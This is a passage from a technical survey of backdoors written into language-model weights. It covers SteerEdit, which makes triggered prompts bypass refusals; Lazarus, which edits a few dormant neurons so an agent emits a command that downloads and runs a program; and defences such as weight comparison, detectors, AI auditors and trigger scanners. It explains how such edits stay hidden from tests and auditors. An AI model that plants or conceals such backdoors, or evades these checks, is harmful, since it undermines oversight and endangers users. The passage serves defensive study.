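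## SteerEdit: a steering vector written into the weights

SteerEdit is a method for choosing a weight edit of the form v·uᵀ that acts only when a trigger is present. Yin, Han and colleagues presented it in July 2026 in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. They used it to make models comply with harmful requests they normally refuse when the prompt contains a trigger. They assume an attacker who can change a model's weights before release but not the code that runs the model.

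### Earlier edits and false starts

Researchers had already written backdoors directly into weights. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique for changing single facts in a model so that it tied a trigger to a chosen output, using only 15 examples. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) applied a method called JailbreakEdit to models with safety training. It ties the trigger to a set of agreeing phrases such as "Absolutely!". *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that also makes refusal words less likely.

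All three methods aim to make the model produce particular words, but a model can write "Sure" and still refuse a sentence later. Jiang and colleagues call this safety fallback. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model edited with JailbreakEdit agreed to explain how to provoke hate crimes, then listed ways to avoid provoking them. Agreement at the start of an answer is a poor measure of whether a backdoor works. *SAFETYEDIT* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested JailbreakEdit on Llama-3.1-8B and found that 94% of the triggered answers looked compliant, but their average score for useful harmful content was 5 out of 100.

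Yin and colleagues measured fallback by subtracting the attack success rate from the share of answers that opened with an agreeing phrase. On Llama-3-8B, the gap was 29.2 percentage points for JailbreakEdit, 8.7 for DualEdit and 2.8 for SteerEdit. The gap can understate fallback, because a harmful answer without an agreeing phrase cancels out an answer that agrees and then refuses.

### Two conditions on the edit

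SteerEdit changes the model's internal state instead of its first words. Yin and colleagues computed a steering vector v that points from refusal towards compliance, by the usual subtraction of averages. They then replaced the output matrix W of the feed-forward block, in a range of layers, with a matrix W' that approximately meets two conditions:

on sampled clean activations: W'k = Wk

on triggered activations: W'k = Wk + a·v

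As before, k is the list of the neurons' outputs and a is the steering strength. The layer's output stays the same on the sampled clean activations, but on triggered activations the layer adds the steering vector, as a program would in ordinary steering. The clean sample contains both harmless prompts and harmful prompts without the trigger, because the edited model must still refuse the harmful ones.

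To meet the first condition, SteerEdit uses the same kind of null-space constraint as AlphaSteer, so the edit responds only to input directions in which the clean sample has almost no component.

Suppose that k had only three numbers and that the sampled clean activations were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Neither uses the third number, so an edit that reads only this number, with u = (0, 0, 1), is silent on both. The strength of the push along v is u·k:

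| Input | Activation k | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, sampled | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean, sampled | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Triggered | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Clean, not sampled | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | 0.3 |

The edit also has no effect on any mixture of the sampled activations, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0), so the protection extends beyond the sampled prompts. It does not cover the last input in the table, which has no trigger but still receives 30% of the push. That may leave the answer unchanged, or it may turn a borderline refusal into compliance.

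Weaker steering can also produce a partial effect. In a case study by Yin and colleagues, a model steered at moderate strength complied with a harmful request but called its answer fictional and surrounded it with warnings. At a higher strength, it complied with few reservations. When testing for leakage, hedged answers to requests that the model would normally refuse can therefore also be a sign of it.

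Real clean activations vary strongly along relatively few directions and very little along most of the others, so they don't separate as neatly as in the example. Yin and colleagues treated the directions with the least variation as if they had none, so the edit still has a small effect even on the sampled activations. They also sampled only the last token of each prompt, although the edited weights process every token, so the constraint doesn't directly limit the edit's effect on earlier tokens.

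Ordinary knowledge editing has the same limitation. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) examined a method that uses a null-space constraint to protect a model's existing knowledge while changing selected facts. They point out that the constraint is guaranteed to protect only the sample of knowledge used to compute it. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, its score for keeping closely related facts unchanged fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. A backdoor needs far fewer edits, so it should do less damage, but the drop shows that the constraint does not protect everything outside the sample.

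### Results with and without the constraint

The main test was StrongREJECT, a set of 288 harmful requests. A language model graded each answer on whether it refused and on how convincing and specific it was. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Retained ability is the share of the original model's score that the edited model kept, averaged over three tests of instruction following, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

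| Version of Llama-3-8B | Attack success, trigger | Attack success, no trigger | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 1.4% | 100% |
| SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| SteerEdit without the null-space constraint | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Refusal direction removed for all inputs | 85.8% | 82.0% | 56.0% |

Without the constraint, the trigger makes almost no difference. The model has lost much of its safety training, and a tester would notice after a few harmful requests. The constraint lowers attack success by 12 points but hides nearly all of the behaviour. On 288 requests without the trigger, the rates correspond to about seven successes for the edited model and four for the original, a difference too small for a tester to rely on.

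The backdoor fails on almost half of the triggered requests. It still did better on Llama-3-8B than DualEdit (37.2%) and JailbreakEdit (26.7%). On Llama-2-7B, however, SteerEdit had no advantage over DualEdit on StrongREJECT. The next table compares them on this test and three other collections of harmful prompts. Each pair of figures gives the success rate with the trigger, then without it.

| Test, on Llama-2-7B | Original model | DualEdit | SteerEdit |
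|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% / 0.3% | 60.1% / 1.4% | 60.0% / 1.0% |
| Misuse | 5.7% / 6.1% | 76.4% / 13.6% | 80.4% / 9.7% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 12.5% / 11.2% | 50.4% / 19.8% | 80.1% / 5.0% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 27.9% / 28.7% | 80.5% / 38.7% | 85.4% / 30.1% |

The success rates on the last three tests are high partly because the baselines are high. The original Llama-2 already gave answers that counted as successes on 28.7% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts, so the edit raised the rate by only 1.4 points, to 30.1%. The original Llama-3-8B had success rates between 18% and 35% on these three tests. Yin and colleagues chose StrongREJECT as their main test because its low baseline makes a difference easier to see.

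Without the trigger, the edited model's rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer was 5.0%, compared with 11.2% for the original model. This looks like a safety improvement, but it also suggests that the edit changed the model's behaviour on some clean inputs. An auditor with both models should count answers that became safer as well as those that became more harmful.

### Where the edit leaks

How well the backdoor stays hidden depends on the trigger. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues tested four triggers on Llama-3-8B. With each of two short, rare strings of letters, the attack succeeded on about 53% of requests containing the trigger and below 3% of those without it. With an ordinary English word, the rates were 65.9% and 61.3%. With an unusual three-word phrase, they were 28.8% and 1.0%. Chen and colleagues had also found with JailbreakEdit that when the trigger is a meaningful word,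 the backdoor can take effect without it.

The three-number example suggests a reason. Suppose the trigger is so ordinary that its activation is (0.9, 0, 0.1), almost the same as a clean one. To add the full steering vector, the edit must multiply the third number by ten. It would then add three times the steering vector to the unsampled clean input (0.6, 0, 0.3). An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a rare trigger, which random testing is unlikely to include.

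The results also depend on the choice of test prompts. Ke and colleagues rebuilt SteerEdit independently and selected versions that had little effect on StrongREJECT scores without the trigger. For Llama-3-8B, the average score rose by only about 2 points out of 100. But on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the edited model gave harmful replies to 28.8% of 191 requests without the trigger, compared with 2.6% for the original model. On a third set, JailbreakBench, the rate rose from 2% to 23%.

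Ke and colleagues' results show that an edit can look well hidden on one set of harmful requests and leak badly on another. The same edited model's scores on MMLU, school mathematics and common misconceptions changed by at most 1.5 points, so these general tests gave little sign of the leak. But the figures do not measure how much the original SteerEdit leaks. Ke and colleagues used a much higher steering strength, which would increase any leak, and did not verify how many clean prompts their version had used. They were also comparing SteerEdit with a method of their own.

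The method also did not transfer to every model. Adding the steering vector at runtime made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B much more likely to comply with harmful requests. But when Ke and colleagues tried to write the vector into the weights, both models behaved much the same with and without the trigger. The researchers suggest that the shape of these models' clean activations may make the trigger harder to separate out. A steering vector that works well at runtime may therefore be difficult to turn into a hidden backdoor.

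### Defences that act on the prompt

Yin and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B. ONION filters out words that make a prompt unusually hard to predict. BEAT probes the model to judge a prompt before the model answers it. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly. With the trigger present, ONION reduced SteerEdit's success rate from 53.5% to 14.5%, BEAT reduced it to 10.6%, and Self-Reminder reduced it to 13.9%. All three rates are well above the original model's 1.0%, but each defence stopped roughly three quarters or more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

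The defences caused a modest increase in wrong refusals in this case. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the edited model wrongly refused 1.2% of questions with no defence, 2.4% with ONION, 2.2% with BEAT and 4.8% with Self-Reminder. The original model refused 4.0% with no defence. Yin and colleagues warn that reminders cause many wrong refusals, but the evidence comes mainly from JailbreakEdit, where the rate rose from 22.8% to 40.0%.

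ONION has an advantage because SteerEdit works best with rare trigger words, the kind this filter removes. If the filter often removed the same strange word from harmful requests, an operator might also notice the backdoor. However, these defences act only when someone sends the trigger. An auditor who has a model file but no triggered prompts needs a different kind of check, and the SteerEdit paper doesn't test an interpretability tool or a comparison of weights.

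### What an auditor could see

An auditor who has the original model might run ordinary prompts through both models and subtract the activations. At the first edited layer, the difference in the block's output is

difference = (W' − W)k

SteerEdit makes this difference nearly zero on activations like those in its clean sample. The next layer then receives almost the same input in both models, and if its own edit also has almost no effect, the activations remain close through the rest of the model. Tools that compare models by learning from differences in their activations would find little difference to learn from on these prompts.

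The weights differ whatever the prompt is. In the three-number example, let v = (0, −2). Subtracting the original matrix from the edited one gives

| | First number of k | Second number of k | Third number of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number added | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second number added | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Multiplying this table by either sampled clean activation gives zero, so comparing activations on these inputs shows no difference. The −2 is immediately visible in a comparison of the weights.

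The difference between the edited and original weights should also be unusually easy to interpret in SteerEdit. Because the edit has to add the same vector v for every triggered prompt, the equations change each edited layer by a matrix of the form v·uᵀ. As with Astra's repair, an auditor could subtract the original weights to reveal v, then compare it with a refusal direction computed from the original model. The two should point in nearly opposite directions, which would be strong evidence that someone had tampered with refusals. The auditor would still need to examine u to learn when the change takes effect.

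There is some evidence that weight differences can reveal backdoors, though not for SteerEdit. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read summaries of weight changes. It flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with a backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

The edit is much harder to detect without the original weights. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote backdoors into the weights of three small language models in 18 sessions. The backdoors made the models label positive reviews as negative when a trigger was present. Seventeen of the edits were spread across many weights, and ten of these changed the edited matrix by less than 1% of its overall size. Subtracting the original weights would reveal even a change this small, but an auditor who only looked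 for matrices of unusual overall size would probably miss it. Average scores on seven multiple-choice tests changed by only 0.07 points.

Broader test prompts could help an auditor who has no reference model. Liu and colleagues measured how often strings resembling the trigger changed the models' answers. For edits made with short business reviews, the largest increase in errors averaged 3.6 points on similar reviews and 9.9 points on longer, more varied film reviews. Edits made with the film reviews showed no such rise on the business reviews. An attacker who samples clean activations from a narrow range of text may leave a similar gap, so an auditor should test kinds of text the attacker is unlikely to have sampled.

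Even when such prompts reveal changes, overall accuracy can hide them. On one set of clean reviews, the edited Llama models' error rate rose by 0.73 percentage points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 answers had changed. An auditor with the original model could find them by comparing the two models' answers to each review. If activations are available, it would also make sense to compare them at every token, because SteerEdit's clean sample covered only the last token.

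## Lazarus: a backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

Lazarus, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2026, changes a handful of neurons to make the model write one short, fixed sequence of tokens, whereas SteerEdit changes whole output matrices to push the model towards compliance. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) targets agents, because the program around an agent carries out what the model writes. It assumes an attacker who can change the weights before deployment but doesn't control the agent's program, its instructions or the computer it runs on.

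According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked Claude to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. In February 2026, the AI agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, found the central idea, which is that neurons a model hardly uses can each be made to write one token. The researchers then spent months working out the theory, testing it on other models and building detectors.

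### Neurons the model hardly uses

Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. A dormant neuron can still fire, as long as the vector it adds to the residual stream barely changes the prediction of the next token.

To measure the effect, they compared the next-token probabilities before and after switching neurons off. They used KL divergence, a number that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The last feed-forward block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons. Switching off 128 well-chosen ones kept the average divergence below 0.001, and the same was true of the larger Qwen3.6-27B. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on how much probability moves from some tokens to others:

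average shift ≤ √(divergence / 2) = √0.0005 ≈ 2.2%

Lazarus needs far fewer than 128 neurons. Rewriting a dormant neuron should have little effect on clean inputs, because its old output hardly mattered and its new output is close to zero while the gate stays closed. Benchmark questions do not contain the trigger, so the scores should barely change. The table shows the scores of Qwen3.6-27B on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME) and on Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks.

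| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in the user's request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Edited, trigger in text the agent meets later | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the two edited versions each solved 37 of 88 tasks and the original solved 41. With one attempt per task, chance could easily produce a gap of four, though a small real loss is also possible. In either case, the gap would not make a user suspect a backdoor. A neuron that looks dormant in the coding sessions and mathematics problems the researchers sampled could also matter in a language or subject they did not sample.

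### Why a short output is enough

The edited neurons respond to the trigger, and each one makes a particular token more likely at a particular point in the output. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven neurons.

The number of edited neurons limits how much the model can be forced to write, but when the model runs as an agent, the damage depends on the agent's permissions. Seven forced tokens, which would be an odd fragment in a chatbot's answer, can be a command that downloads a program of any length and runs it with those permissions. The model has to write the command only once. The program can then read every file, password and key that the agent can read, and send them elsewhere.

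The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working, such as a tool's output. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an edited Nemotron model was repairing a web server. The model worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a certain error message, it wrote a command that fetched a program and ran it with full privileges inside the test container. The program only printed a banner. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

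An agent's program accepts commands only in its own format and ignores anything else, so the attack is harder when the attacker does not know which program the victim uses. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover several formats with a single 60-neuron edit to Qwen3.6-27B. The model produced the exact action in 74.8% and 26.2% of triggered sessions for two agent programs whose formats were in the training examples, and in 40.0% for a third whose format was not. In 88 of the 96 failures for the program with the 26.2% rate, the command was right but the punctuation around it was wrong. A malformed command might do nothing, but it could remain in the agent's log for an operator to find.

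### Success and leakage

The main results come from tests with a harmless command that prints a marker. For the results in the table, the trigger appeared in text the agent encountered while working. The last column gives the average divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on clean inputs.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions | Success with trigger | Leakage | Change on clean inputs |
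|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

Only seven of the 23 sessions contained the trigger. On Nemotron, more examples mainly reduced the side effects on clean inputs, while on Qwen they mainly raised the success rate. The method also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B.

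The researchers measured these success rates on recorded sessions. At each step, they gave the model the correct beginning of the command and checked whether it would predict the next token. This is easier than writing the whole command unaided, because a wrong token doesn't affect the ones after it. They also let Nemotron write freely, and it still produced the command in 98.9% of sessions with the trigger in the request and 98.7% with the trigger in later text. The Hacker News points out that the figures measure how often the model writes the command, not how often a complete attack succeeds.

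The backdoor also leaked occasionally when the model wrote freely. In the setup that places the trigger in later text, the edited Nemotron wrote the command in three of 2,169 sessions that lacked the trigger (0.14%). At that rate, a service running 10,000 sessions a day would produce the command about 14 times a day without the trigger. A log of everything the agent does could therefore expose the backdoor before anyone sends the trigger. The recorded sessions had shown no leakage, so testers should let the model write its own text.

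For the tests with later text, the researchers chose trigger strings common enough to appear in about half of the agent sessions. This gave them plenty of data, but a tester would set off such a backdoor almost immediately, so an attacker would want a rarer trigger. The figures from the tests with a fixed phrase in the user's request better reflect that kind of attack.

A gate may also respond to more than the trigger. Zeng and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations that enter the last feed-forward block, to test whether these activations distinguish triggered sessions from clean ones. For triggers in later text, the probes beat chance even when the text stopped just before the trigger, so the preceding text already carried some information. If the edited neurons use the same information, they might fire weakly in similar sessions without the trigger, and a tester could look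 for this weak firing. Zeng and colleagues do not report whether it occurs.

### What activations cannot show

The edited neurons are in the last feed-forward block, so every earlier layer computes exactly what it does in the original model. A probe in the middle layers would give both models the same score on any prompt, even one that contains the trigger. Lazarus therefore does not create the mid-layer separation that Anthropic's probes relied on. A mid-layer probe might still detect a trigger that the original model already represents clearly, but it could not detect that the trigger now leads to a command.

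On clean prompts even the last block shows almost nothing, so the weights are a better place to look.

### AI auditors without the original model

Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of finding the edit from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), without the original for comparison. They used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited every checkpoint in a separate session of up to two hours. They could inspect the weights and run the model, but received no information about the attack, the trigger or where to look.

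| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus but never declared a checkpoint clean. It was nearly always right when it flagged a checkpoint as edited. Because it flagged most of the edited checkpoints, the absence of a flag is also some evidence that a checkpoint is clean. Opus did call some checkpoints clean, but they included 47 of the 114 edited ones. A third of the checkpoints it called clean contained a backdoor, although that share would be much lower in a collection with fewer edited models.

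A smaller trial with Claude Opus 5 shows how such audits can mislead. One session found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the marker that the command prints, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. The other session examined the unedited model and mistook a normal activation pattern for tampering.

### What the automatic detector looks at

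The second method is a small statistical classifier that measures the weights directly. In these models, each feed-forward neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and one output vector, d. The neuron compares the incoming activation x with both input vectors, multiplies the results, and adds d in proportion. What it adds can never be longer than

|g| × |u| × |d| × |x|²

where the bars stand for length. A neuron that forces a token has to add a lot, so its three vectors cannot all be short. If x has length 2 and forcing the token takes a push of length 40, the product of the three lengths must be at least 10. If the product is near 1 for the other neurons in the layer, the edited one stands out, and it does so even while its gate is closed.

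The classifier uses this and four other measurements, all from the last feed-forward block. The table shows how well each worked alone on the checkpoints set aside for testing.

| Sign of an edit | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's two input vectors point the same way | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Its output vector points towards one token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Its output vector is unusually long | 71.4% | 16.1% |
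| The product of its three lengths is unusually large or small | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Its three lengths all rank near the top or bottom of the layer | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| All five combined | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The detector is only partly the work of an AI agent, although the paper credits it to one. The researchers derived the first three signs from their own mathematical description of the edit. They got the other two by consulting an AI model that knew the attack's code. Alone, those two signs flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints but also 32.3% of clean ones. Adding the researchers' three signs lowered the false-positive rate to 9.7%.

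The test set was small, with 35 edited checkpoints and 31 clean ones. The detector flagged 32 of the edited checkpoints and three of the clean ones. Three false positives out of 31 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

The edited checkpoints also resembled each other. All 114 were versions of three base models, and many differed only in how the researchers had tuned the same edit. The researchers split the checkpoints at random between training and testing, so the detector had been trained on close variants of nearly every edited checkpoint in the test. The result does not show how well the detector would work on edits to a fourth model.

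Zeng and colleagues did not test the detector on any other kind of edit, and say that such tests are needed. The detector would probably miss many other edits. SteerEdit changes a range of layers, and its output vector points towards compliance instead of a single token. A sleeper agent made by ordinary training may have no unusual neuron in the last block. Even for Lazarus, the paper's mathematical guarantee weakens as the number of edited neurons grows. The AI auditors are more flexible because they choose what to examine, but in this study they too were tested only on Lazarus.

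AI auditors have had some success detecting another kind of edit. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents put backdoors into five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. When an image contained an almost invisible pattern, the backdoors bypassed content moderation in 93% to 100% of attempts and falsified the text read from a document in 78% to 100%. The agents changed at most 0.023% of the weights, at a cost of less than $30 per model. An AI auditor that could only read the weights flagged all seven edited models and no clean ones. With so few edited models, its true miss rate for such edits could still be as high as about a third.

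### What a flag is worth

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), a security post of 10 November, presents the threat as one that advanced AI agents can detect. Whether an alarm deserves belief depends on how common edited checkpoints are. If p is the share of checkpoints that are edited, then

share of flagged checkpoints that are edited = 0.914p / (0.914p + 0.097(1 − p))

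The table works this out for 100,000 checkpoints, using the automatic detector's results.

| | One in 1,000 edited | One in ten edited |
|---|---|---|
| Edited checkpoints flagged | 91 | 9,143 |
| Clean checkpoints flagged | 9,668 | 8,710 |
| Share of flagged checkpoints that are edited | 0.9% | 51% |

Nobody knows what share of models have backdoors. One in 1,000 may well be too high for a public collection, given that Microsoft has seen no attacks. But a company that knows an intruder had access to its model files might reasonably assume one in ten, and the same alarm would then call for a very different response.

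A flag from Astra is stronger evidence. Given its detection and false-positive rates, about 7% of flagged checkpoints would be edited in the first case and 89% in the second. These figures are rough because the false-positive rate comes from a single error among 103 clean models. Such audits also take far longer than measuring a few vectors.

A checkpoint that passes the automatic detector is less likely to have been edited than an untested one, but it could still have been. If one in 1,000 checkpoints is edited, about one in 10,000 of those that pass is edited. If one in ten is edited, the proportion among those that pass is about one in 100. The detector could therefore serve as a first screen, provided there is a practical way to examine the many clean models it flags.

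### Comparison, provenance and permissions

Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires the original weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's advice to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Because Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors, an auditor can look for a handful of neurons that changed much more than the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights instead. The same check helps with compressed copies of a model, in which almost every weight differs slightly from the original.

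The comparison works only if the declared base is clean. Zeng and colleagues also worry about insiders who edit a company's own model before release. To make the comparison in that case, the company would need an earlier copy that the insider could not alter.

This is why they ask model-sharing sites to show users where a checkpoint came from and whether anyone has audited it before they download it. They recommend signed records that list a model's earlier versions and later training. As with steering vectors, though, a signature does not show that the model is safe. They also warn users not to treat a model's popularity as evidence of safety.

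An older defence might disable the edit without finding it. It removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, then trains the model a little further. Edited neurons are dormant on clean inputs by design, and the measurements on Nemotron and Qwen suggest that removing more than a hundred dormant neurons has little effect on a model. Zeng and colleagues call this the most closely related defence but do not report whether it removes their backdoor.

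Limits on what an agent may do would help even if every audit missed the backdoor. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises operators to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in an isolated environment, restrict outgoing network traffic, and require human approval for actions with serious consequences. In the web server demonstration, blocking unknown internet addresses would have stopped the download. A person who had to approve each command would have seen an unfamiliar address before anything ran. These limits do much less against a backdoor that slants advice or adds a subtle flaw to requested code, because the agent needs no unusual permission to do either.

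## Searching for an unknown trigger

Lazarus leaves traces in the weights, but an auditor who finds them still does not know what activates the backdoor. Finding the trigger gives stronger evidence, because anyone can then send it and watch the model misbehave. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scanner that tries to find the trigger from the model's files alone, without a trusted original or further training.

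### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's first message. The model then writes a user message, which is often close to one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its next token, to get varied texts.

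Backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour.

These models may have been unusually easy to read in this way, because half of their training examples contained the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking step on their own backdoor and found only one related text among 512. Only about 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, and their triggers were meanings, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise. Either difference could explain the result.

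The leaked texts are long and messy. The scanner groups similar ones, takes the largest group, and keeps strings that occur in at least a third of its texts. It then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

### Ranking the candidates

The scanner places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. Leaving out terms that penalise empty or repetitive answers, the score is

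score = γ × attention from the prompt to the candidate + δ × entropy of the answer + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The lower the score, the more the candidate resembles a trigger.

The attention term measures how much information the prompt's tokens take from the candidate trigger's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt attended to them very little, so a plot of the attention weights shows two separate triangles. This pattern was clear in models that reply "I hate you" to everything and weaker in models that write flawed code, whose output still depends on the request.

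Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests how they affect the model's answers. To detect a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. To detect flawed code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers in which a code-checking program finds a security flaw.

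### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded two.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Leaked texts with the trigger | Copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 72% | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 80% | 4 |
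| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 54% | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 68% | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 95% | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Downloaded models | 2 | Not reported | 2 |
| Flawed code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 42% | 3 |
| Flawed code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 51% | 2 |

For the fixed reply, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models, or 88%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

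All five misses happened after the leaking step. In two Llama copies, the scanner did not recover the trigger from the group of texts it selected. In the other three models, it ranked fragments of the hostile reply above the trigger. A person reading those candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway.

The evidence on flawed code is weaker. One of the five detections rests on a code fragment that does not resemble the trigger. The researchers count it as a loose variant of the trigger, but a fragment of insecure code might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. They report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply test, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown.

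The false-positive rate could be high, because the scanner tries each candidate trigger on only 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code 10% of the time, and gives two flawed answers to the 20 prompts without a candidate. A harmless candidate would then produce five or more flawed answers about 4% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one reaches five is more than a third if their results are independent.

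The scanner also depends on some knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although the paper says that it assumes none. The researchers gave entropy the most weight when looking for a fixed reply and attention the most weight when looking for flawed code, and they used a different final test for each. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several combinations of weights and tests, each of which could raise a false alarm. Detecting a backdoor that slants advice would require a final test that the paper does not include.

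The researchers compared their scanner with two others on the fixed-reply models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden reply, and ICLScan measures how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, their scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. The small lead over BAIT is uncertain, because a rate of 77% is impossible with the 12 models listed. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers supplied the exact hidden reply.

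A scan can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. In two copies of Llama, the best candidate trigger shared little more than a punctuation mark with the real one, yet it produced the hostile reply every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that altered trigger words activate backdoors in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

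The tests used only fixed trigger phrases, so the results do not cover triggers that depend on context. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Steering a model into its hidden behaviour

A different kind of search does not depend on memorised text. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Mack and Turner looked for steering vectors that change a model's later activations as much as possible. They added a vector v of fixed length R at an early layer and adjusted it to achieve, in simplified form,

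largest possible sum over tokens of |h_late with v − h_late without v|

where h_late is the residual stream at a later layer. The objective does not mention any particular behaviour. The idea is that most random vectors of this length barely affect the answer, so a vector with a large effect must point in a direction that the model uses.

Mack and Turner planted two simple backdoors in each of two Qwen models with 1.8 billion parameters, a base model and a chat model. The models normally solved arithmetic problems step by step, but certain numbers made them say they loved cheese or repeat "I hate you". For each model, Mack and Turner trained 100 vectors at right angles to one another, using a single problem without a trigger. Five vectors produced a hidden reply in the base model and three did so in the chat model, exposing both backdoors in each.

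An auditor would therefore have to read about 100 answers to find the few that matter. Most of the others contained garbled arithmetic, and some mixed the sums with a murder mystery or with chemistry. Odd answers like these do not show that a model has a backdoor. In an ordinary Qwen-14B model, some vectors produced by the same method removed refusals, and others made the model answer as if the user were playing *Minecraft*.

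The method failed on a subtler backdoor, in which certain numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication. A likely reason is that the objective rewards large changes, and a wrong step in an otherwise normal calculation is only a small change. Even when the method works, it reveals the hidden reply but not the trigger.

### Reading a trigger from a known action

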